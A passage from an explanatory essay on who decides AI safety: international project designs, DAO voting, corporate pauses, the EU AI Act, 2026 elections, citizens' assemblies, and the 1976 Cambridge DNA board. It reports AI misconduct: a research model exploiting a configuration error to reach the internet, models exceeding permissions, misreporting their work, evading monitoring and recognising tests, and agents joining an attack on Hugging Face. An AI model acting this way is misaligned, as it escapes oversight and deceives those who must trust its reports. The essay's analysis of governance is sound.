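Such a regulator could still abuse its position, for example by approving only the government's friends. But it would have no advanced models of its own to use in a coup, and a company it treated unfairly could complain to the courts or the legislature.

Forethought also proposes ways to stop one developer from getting too far ahead. A leading company might have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Selling weights would spread power, but it would also create more places to steal them from and more companies that could publish them. Alternatively, a central project could do only the first stage of training, test the models for safety, and share them with private companies to adapt and sell.

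A national regulator cannot solve the problem between countries. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if each country follows only its own laws, the country that judges a risky step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If the United States banned publishing a model's weights, a developer elsewhere could still publish similar ones.

### An international project with weighted votes

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a joint project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join by investing. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them.

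Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The treaty reserves 10% for countries in good standing and leaves 23% for other investors, though companies that invest would get no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, while two-thirds would be required for major ones, including decisions about limits on the model constitution, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

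A country's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power. With 52%, the United States would win every ordinary vote even if all the others opposed it. It could also veto major decisions, because the others could not reach the required two-thirds without it. If every share carried votes, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision on their own. Without the support of later members, the United States would therefore need nearly all the founders' votes.

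In its summary of the plan, though not in the draft treaty, Forethought also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need the support of at least five other founders, and any four of them could block it. This requirement would do more to prevent American control than the other founders' 15% of the votes.

The plan also has physical safeguards. The project would encrypt its models' weights and split them among the founding countries. Half of its computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If any founder could use a switch alone, the most pessimistic one would decide whether the project continued. If each of nine founders had a 5% chance of wrongly shutting down a safe project, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would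 do so. The founders might accept this risk because the project could restart after a mistaken shutdown, but Forethought doubts that the United States would.

Forethought gives two reasons for fixed and weighted votes. One vote per country would give people in small countries far more influence than people in large ones. With one vote per person, a country might gain control by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Fixed shares would prevent this but could become badly out of date, so the arrangement would be temporary. The draft treaty requires a permanent replacement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

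Most of humanity would have little or no say in the meantime. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people matters much more than extending the coalition to all eight billion. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part. These are practical reasons to start with a coalition of democracies, but people elsewhere would still share the risks without an equal vote.

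Forethought tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option. This doesn't flatly contradict its earlier verdict against a single Western project, because several governments would share control. But its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to lead to a solution to alignment. Good regulation of private companies might also carry less risk of bureaucracy and concentrated power.

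### Votes for sale

Some supporters of decentralised control would do without governments. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online communities that make decisions by voting. They often carry out those decisions using a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. Members usually vote with tradable digital tokens, and holding more tokens gives them more votes. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that DAOs have run systems worth billions of dollars for over a decade, which makes them a useful test of decentralised governance.

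Token voting has had discouraging results. Allen and colleagues describe it as inherently plutocratic, because people with more money can buy more power. Many members don't vote, which makes control by a minority easier. If the holders of 10% of the tokens vote, a group with just over 5% can decide for everyone. Members can delegate their votes to representatives, which raises participation but tends to give more power to people who are already rich or well known. Outsiders can also buy votes.

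DAOs have tried to limit the power of large token holders. Under one version of quadratic voting, a member's votes equal the square root of her tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes rather than 10,000. But if she splits her tokens among 10,000 fake accounts, she gets all 10,000 votes back. Preventing this requires identity checks, which conflict with blockchain users' wish for privacy. Many DAOs also let a small security council overturn a vote if it suspects fraud, which leaves the final say with a few trusted people.

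This record is weak evidence against citizens' assemblies, because their members cannot buy their seats. But it shows that a few people can control a system that is formally decentralised.

A DAO for AI would also have difficulty enforcing its members' decisions. When members vote to spend the organisation's money, software on the blockchain can pay it out automatically, but developers train AI models on ordinary computers that the blockchain doesn't control. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put down a deposit, which they would lose if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as the members decided. Researchers cannot yet produce such a proof for the most advanced models.

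## How have companies, governments and voters decided on AI safety so far?

No international project or online community of token holders controls frontier AI today. The actual decisions have come from company boards and executives, from presidents and legislatures, and in 2026 from voters in local referendums. Seven of them compare as follows:

| Decision | Who decided | How quickly | On what information | Could outsiders check or enforce it? |
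|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses its chief executive (November 2023) | The board of the non-profit that controlled the company | Overnight, but he was back within five days | What the directors knew of his conduct | No |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | The company | When it chose | Its own view of the risks and of its rivals | They could read the new policy but not block it |
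| OpenAI pauses training (September 2026) | The company | At once, for 11 days | Its own records of an incident | Barely |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | The company | Before release | Mainly its own tests | No |
| The European Union (EU) regulates general-purpose models | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | More than five years from proposal to enforcement | Published drafts, with evidence from experts and industry | Yes |
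| Six companies sign the White House accord (September 2026) | The president and the companies | At one meeting | Talks with the companies | Not by law |
| Towns and counties vote on data centres (November 2026) | Local voters | On a fixed election day | Campaigns, news and local experience | Yes, apart from nine advisory votes |

The companies could act quickly because few people had to agree, but for the same reason, nobody outside could hold them to their decisions.

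### Companies that pause and change their minds

In 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board could legally dismiss the company's leaders to serve its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

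The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's board was trying to put safety before profit when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, as people often say. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the firing, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the board had the legal power to fire Altman but could not make its decision hold once the staff refused to work under it. The directors had also explained themselves so briefly that employees had no particular reason to accept the decision.

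Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

One reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a serious disadvantage, and that is when the company is most likely to be in a close race. Customers, governments and rivals who had relied on the promise had no say in its removal. Even so, Anthropic announced a voluntary delay in November, nine months after dropping the pledge.

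OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in two months. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

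Outsiders had little way to judge whether OpenAI was right to restart training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The pause also lasted only 11 days, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would wait a year if safety required it.

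OpenAI scrapped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what it had permission to do, or at telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

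OpenAI released GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles the second reason for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading monitoring. It may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but the quoted passages don't compare the two.

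Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't show that commercial pressure set the date, but the people who judged the model good enough to release worked for the company that would profit from it, and nobody else had the authority to overrule them.

### Laws with force and promises without it

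The EU's AI Act gives outsiders much more power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble lists failures of control and alignment among the risks that developers of the most powerful models must address.

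In the five years before the Commission could use these powers, developers moved from chatbots to agents that work unsupervised for hours. But the Act sets general duties to assess and reduce risk, so its drafters didn't have to foresee agents for it to cover them.

The EU postponed duties much faster than it created them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules would have applied. Companies now have until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay is defensible because rules are hard to enforce without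 standards. But it also rewards slow work on the standards, and companies that would rather not comply help to write them.

In the United States, the enforceable laws on frontier models come from the states. California's governor vetoed a demanding safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traces SB 53 to an independent report that the state commissioned from scholars. Specialists supplied the information, and elected politicians decided what to do with it after almost every large AI company had lobbied them.

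SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in November. A fine that small would hardly deter a company from releasing a profitable model. The duty to publish a framework may matter more, because journalists, investors and courts can compare a developer's conduct with what it published. Illinois and New York have also passed transparency laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

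The president has set the pace of federal decisions on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a 21 May signing ceremony for an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the draft. He told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The order he signed in June made the review voluntary. An elected president can thus change national policy on AI safety in a few weeks and reverse it as easily.

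The September accord has even less legal force. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump as saying that the companies are "going to be policing each other", though they can't inspect each other's internal models.

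The accord has become more specific since then. CNA reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to announce, by the end of the month, how they would monitor their models' alignment and keep them from entering other systems in unexpected ways. They also promised minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. No law requires them to meet either date.

### Majorities for regulation, without an agreed form

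Opinion polls show that most Americans want AI regulated. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question is well designed because respondents had to weigh regulation against slower development, whereas almost everybody will say yes if asked only whether AI should be safe.

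However, nobody told respondents how much slower AI would develop or what they might go without as a result. Someone who would accept a one-month delay might object to a ten-year delay.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute chose the wording, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, the result is evidence that many people would put the burden of proof on developers if asked to decide.

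People who support rules on AI may still disagree about what the rules should be. The 64% includes people who want a permanent ban and people who would allow superhuman AI after enough testing. Both groups would agree to stop a release today, but they might vote against each other once a developer claimed to have proof of safety. In the Gallup survey, about seven in ten people wanted independent experts to test AI systems, but those experts could advise a company, advise a regulator or have a veto.

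People who work on AI policy also disagree about what form regulation should take. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports on a panel discussion a week after the November elections. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, wanted a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release, along with liability for harmful products. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought existing liability law could address some specific harms but not a risk to human survival. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, admitted nobody had robust answers for workers who fear losing their jobs.

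In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. It is less clear how much this view affected their votes. In the same poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster on the panel that Mills describes, said that only 1% of respondents in his firm's survey had named AI as what drove their vote.

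Both results could be accurate. A voter who cares about prices, health care and data centres can call all three major factors, but if a pollster makes her pick one, she will probably pick prices. So AI could matter to most voters but decide almost no votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly calls data centres a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. American networks usually share the cost of a single exit poll, so this may not be independent confirmation.

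### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters rarely get to decide about AI directly. In November 2026, the closest they came was voting on local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run models. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 of these measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted to limit construction won in 40 of them.

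Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres. Five were complete bans, 12 were partial bans, and three, all in Maine, stopped construction for six months. Voters also rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, though seven of these were only advisory. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments.

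The 40-to-1 tally probably overstates national opposition. Many of these votes took place because residents had already organised against a project, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Polls are a better guide to national opinion, and they also show a majority against. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults that August, in which 65% opposed building data centres in their own communities. Opposition was 76% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans. The sample included perhaps 300 Republicans, so the 52% figure could easily be five or six points out.

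Opponents in the survey also explained their views in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and the cost of electricity and water in 10%. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. The 40 votes were therefore mostly about living near a data centre, a subject residents know unusually well, rather than about whether advanced AI is safe.

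Local bans on data centres also have a doubtful effect on safety. If a county bans a data centre, the company can build it elsewhere and train a model that behaves the same way. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia. Enough local bans might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but only if places that want the jobs and tax revenue also adopted them.

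Voters in Grove City, Ohio, set a workable threshold when they decided that certain developments need approval in a further public vote if they use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. All three quantities can be measured, so officials can check whether a project exceeds the limits. If voters set a limit on how misaligned a model may be, nobody has a way to measure whether a developer has exceeded it.

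California came closer to a statewide vote on AI itself. OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media each proposed a ballot initiative on chatbots and children. In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require independent safety audits, which California's attorney general would enforce. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other safety groups thought the measure would instead protect technology companies from accountability.

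The Cato Institute says that the data centre measures were the closest AI came to being on the ballot, so Californians evidently never voted on this measure. If they had, they could only have accepted or rejected a text that a regulated company had helped to choose. A group that wanted stricter rules would have had to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures for a rival text or persuade voters that passing no new law was better than passing this one.

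### What the elections decided

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and several had campaigned against data centres and large technology companies. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. He had promised to make the state the centre of AI development but, as opposition grew, said Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. In the Talking Points Memo survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

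Data centres did not necessarily cause the result. Trump strongly supported building them, so people who had turned against him for other reasons might have turned against data centres too. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, and that those who did still mostly voted Republican. An election settles many questions at once, so the winner can claim a mandate on any of them.

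Voters have elected some new House members who know the subject, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. But a federal bill still has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and then get past a president who prefers voluntary commitments.

### Two campaigns with money from AI

Companies that lose an argument with voters can try to influence whom voters elect. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI executives and investors paid for two rival networks of them in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures:

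| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

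The success rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and many of them had no particular record on AI. Two of its races were still undecided when the report appeared.

Bores's race is a better test because the two networks were on opposite sides. He had written New York's AI safety law, and he lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June even though his allies in Public First outspent their opponents by almost two to one. This is evidence that the larger budget doesn't always win. Other state legislators may still have concluded that writing an AI law brings well-funded opposition.

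AI super PAC money seems to have had less effect when more people were paying attention. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the super PACs changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. Sledge's analysis of official records showed that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that their largest spending in those races supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from the state. She lost, although Trump had won there by 18 points in 2024.

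Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, and they often know little about the candidates, so advertising probably has more effect. A network that defeats a critic in a primary also changes who voters can choose from in November, without having to persuade the general public.

Donors can't be sure of getting what they pay for. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who later backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) still puts his and his wife's total contributions at $50 million. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, spent about $224 million in Texas alone, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

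These defeats may understate donors' influence. Blocking a law is easier than passing one, since it takes only 41 senators, and a donor who wants no federal AI law needs access to a few legislators rather than public support. This kind of influence would not show up in election results. Public First is also in an awkward position, because Anthropic would have to obey the rules it is helping to promote. Anthropic might sincerely think the rules are necessary and also benefit if smaller rivals found them harder to afford.

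### Chatbots that change people's minds

Unlike advertising, which shows everyone much the same message, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far nearly 77,000 people in Britain changed their opinions after talking to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use certain strategies made it up to 27% more persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

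Some of the same researchers have since compared AI with skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more impressive because giving money away is a stronger sign of persuasion than moving a slider on a questionnaire.

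In both studies, though, people had agreed to a conversation. During a campaign, most people ignore political messages, and both sides have chatbots. The Cato Institute concludes that AI disinformation did not disrupt the 2026 elections. That may be right, but a chatbot can also persuade people by selecting true facts, which would not count as disinformation and might go unnoticed.

A small effect could still decide a close vote. Suppose a referendum on an AI safety law would pass by 51% to 49%. If 40% of voters discuss it with chatbots, and the chatbots persuade one in twenty of the supporters among them to vote no, support drops by about one percentage point and the law narrowly fails. Millions of people already ask chatbots to explain political questions, and the companies that make them have an interest in the outcome of such a vote. A model could also pick up a bias in training that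 its developer didn't intend, and spread it to voters before anyone measured it.

Officials and directors use chatbots too, so this is not a reason to leave decisions to them. A model that can out-argue a champion debater could presumably persuade a regulator that it is safe.

### The disasters nobody sees

Nobody can tell from the record which of these ways of deciding has made AI safer, because prevented disasters don't appear in it.

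Waiting several more years would help little in judging whether an AI safety law works. Suppose a law cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then 90%, compared with 82% if the law has no effect. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the law worked would be only about 53% confident after ten years without a catastrophe.

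Comparing places doesn't show whether an AI safety law works either. Researchers can find out whether a speed limit saves lives by comparing roads with and without one, but people in California and Texas use the same AI models. If California's law makes a developer more careful, Texans benefit too, so the two states will have similar safety records whether or not the law works.

Less serious incidents are more common and would be better evidence if someone counted them the same way everywhere. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after finding this activity in a review of its own records. A rival that had reported no such incidents might have safer agents, or it might not have reviewed its records.

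## Which safety decisions can the public make, and which need specialists?

AI is too new for its record to show which safety decisions ordinary people can make well, but genetic engineering has a longer record. In 1976, a group of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, none of them research scientists, spent months considering whether Harvard and MIT could safely combine genes from different organisms, then advised the city on what to allow.

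### The Cambridge board

Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at P3, the second highest of four levels of physical containment. Some of its biologists objected, and Nobel laureates took both sides (Cambridge Day, 2026). After two public hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

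The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two other kinds of board. If he had mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the supporters and opponents would have competed to win over the neutral members. If he had appointed scientists, he would have struggled to find any who had not already made up their minds, because a dispute among scientists had caused the problem.

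Sullivan appointed nine residents instead. They included the city's health commissioner, who chaired the group, an infectious disease specialist, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors. The group was not strictly a citizens' assembly, because Sullivan chose the members himself, and they knew more about medicine than a group chosen by lot would have.

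They had to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. They could hire scientific consultants, ask for laboratory plans, and request reports from the universities' own safety committees. Cambridge Day, which says there were only seven members, reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. *Testing 'God's Law'*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

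The board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with some extra precautions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them.

In February 1977, the council voted 9–0 to turn almost all the recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 laboratories to use organisms weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside. The universities had to try to monitor whether those organisms were living in their workers' intestines, and report any unusual illnesses. The city banned experiments that needed stronger containment. A new city committee could visit laboratories, violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner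 could close a facility.

### How far the Cambridge case applies to AI

The Cambridge board's excellent reputation deserves some caution. Rae Goodell, quoted in *A Controversy On Tape*, wrote that people considered the process democratic and the outcome reasonable, but the same history describes how Cambridge became something of a myth about public participation.

Cambridge Day reports that nobody has linked a public health crisis to this research in the fifty years since. This is weaker evidence for lay boards than it seems, because if the research was fairly safe all along, a board that approved everything would have had the same success. The research's supporters had both better data and more polished arguments, and Cambridge never faced the harder test of a dangerous technology with equally polished supporters. The case is better evidence that people without research experience can learn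 enough to set sensible conditions, and that experts on both sides can respect the result.

It is also some evidence that strict local rules don't have to drive an industry away. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes research by Robin Scheffler, who argues that clear rules gave lenders and property developers the confidence to pay for laboratories. When the city accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, Biogen, a biotechnology company, reminded officials to put them back. But biotechnology companies also wanted to be near the universities, whose staff they hired, whereas an AI developer can train a model in another state and sell it to the same customers.

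The biggest difference is what inspectors can check. The Cambridge board could build on the NIH's list of precautions, and a laboratory could test whether a strain of bacteria died when it was supposed to. AI developers have no comparable list of precautions that would make a model aligned, and no reliable way to confirm that it is. The moratorium also paused the city's riskier research for six months while the board worked. A board studying frontier AI today would be learning about models that developers were already replacing.

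### Four jobs for an assembly

AI safety involves several kinds of decision, so asking whether the public can decide about it is too broad. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four jobs that people might give a citizens’ assembly: setting values and acceptable risk, diagnosing technical incidents, responding to emergencies, and reviewing afterwards how institutions behaved. The attack on Hugging Face involved all four.

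Before the attack, an assembly could have decided how much risk a company may impose on outsiders when it tests a model's hacking ability. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this kind of work and cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a national emissions target into concrete proposals while discussing who should bear the burden. Like that convention, an assembly on hacking tests could take its time.

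To work out why about 700 agents joined the attack, investigators had to sort through a huge number of messages and understand how the test's scoring worked. Xiyue would leave this to specialists, because assemblies are slow and rarely have the knowledge, and because sharing the details widely could create new dangers. For example, a full account of how the agents broke in might help somebody repeat the attack.

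When OpenAI's security alarm went off, somebody had to act within hours. Xiyue argues that an assembly should meet before any emergency and set limits on what officials may do in one. It could decide, for example, whether an official may disconnect a company's data centre from the internet, for how long, and whom she must tell. She could then act at once, within limits the public had already accepted.

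Finally, an assembly could judge months later whether the company and the officials had behaved responsibly.

The four jobs overlap more than Xiyue's division suggests. To judge whether OpenAI's leaders should have understood the warning signs in early July, assembly members would need to know what the signs looked like at the time and what a competent engineer would have concluded from them. They would depend on the specialists' diagnosis, and if those specialists worked for OpenAI, the assembly would be relying on the company's own account to review it. The Cambridge board also had to go beyond values and consider whether P3 research might harm public health. That is largely a factual question, and the board could handle it only because it had months to listen to experts disagree.

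### Frazier's constitution council

Several writers have proposed institutions for the first job, setting values. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions from a pool of candidates, without drafting any themselves. Frontier developers, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidates.

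The council's choice would matter because developers could sell a model to the federal government only if they had trained it on one of the three constitutions. Developers could refuse and lose the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard. This would give the public more influence than it had in any of the companies' own trials, where the company could ignore the public's answers.

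The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would help prepare the briefings and check the candidate constitutions for gaps and undue risks. It would also test models trained on each one. If new capabilities made one of the constitutions inadequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments.

Frazier's argument depends on the claim that whoever shapes a model's constitution shapes the model. He points out that developers have become steadily better at training models to follow their constitutions, though he accepts that they haven't solved alignment. Where training fails, the model will break a rule whose wording the council chose. The council would also have power only over what the government buys, so it could not govern a research model that a developer never sells, like the one responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

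Letting each developer choose among three constitutions creates another weakness, because they could all pick the least demanding one. Government models might then be only as safe as the weakest of the three. The council could avoid this by requiring the same safety rules in all three and letting them differ on matters such as tone and politics.

### Landemore's three tiers

Frazier's council would represent one country, but Landemore wants to consult the world. If there were several years to spare, she would prefer to hold assemblies in as many countries as possible and finish with a global one. Because there may not be, she proposes starting with something faster and adding the slower stages as time allows:

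1. AI models ask people everywhere what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models combine the answers into a short draft constitution.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems running the discussions, and correct it.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

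Only a few companies could run the first stage. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Gemini and Meta AI have similar numbers. No government has ever been able to ask so many people the same question in the same week and collect their answers.

Landemore acknowledges that the users of these products may not represent humanity, and that nobody could easily see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. She suggests that several models could debate the draft and leave a record of their disagreements, though a few companies would still control all of them. On representation, she replies that the men who wrote most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected those constitutions instead of discarding them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the correction often took more than a century. Her plan does allow for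 faster correction, since the third stage could replace the first draft entirely.

A text that most of the world accepts may also be too general to settle a safety decision. Nearly everyone would agree that AI systems should not escape human control. They would probably disagree about how large a chance of escape is worth accepting for a new cancer drug, and a developer needs to know this to decide whether to release a model. Landemore wants the first stage to report differences between regions, which would at least show where people disagree.

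### Landemore and Tang's trusted witness

A statement of values won't slow anybody down if each country expects its rivals to keep racing. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, describe a race between American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The main American argument against regulating the companies is that China will win if America slows down, so Landemore and Tang think ending the race with China would remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

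They argue that both races are stag hunts, a kind of game named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the others. Here, the stag is AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

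Suppose two countries each choose whether to slow down or race, and the first country's results are worth:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 50 | 10 |
| It races | 40 | 30 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 50p + 10(1 − p) to it and racing is worth 40p + 30(1 − p). Slowing down is better only if p is more than two-thirds. A country that is 60% sure its rival will slow down will therefore race, even though both would be better off if they slowed down together. If inspectors made it 70% sure, it would slow down without anyone forcing it to.

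This works only if a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown. Suppose racing alone were worth 70 instead of 40, the same as skipping the tests in the earlier example of two companies sharing a market. Each country would then do better by racing, whatever its rival did, and no amount of trust would help. The countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need enforceable penalties to get out of it.

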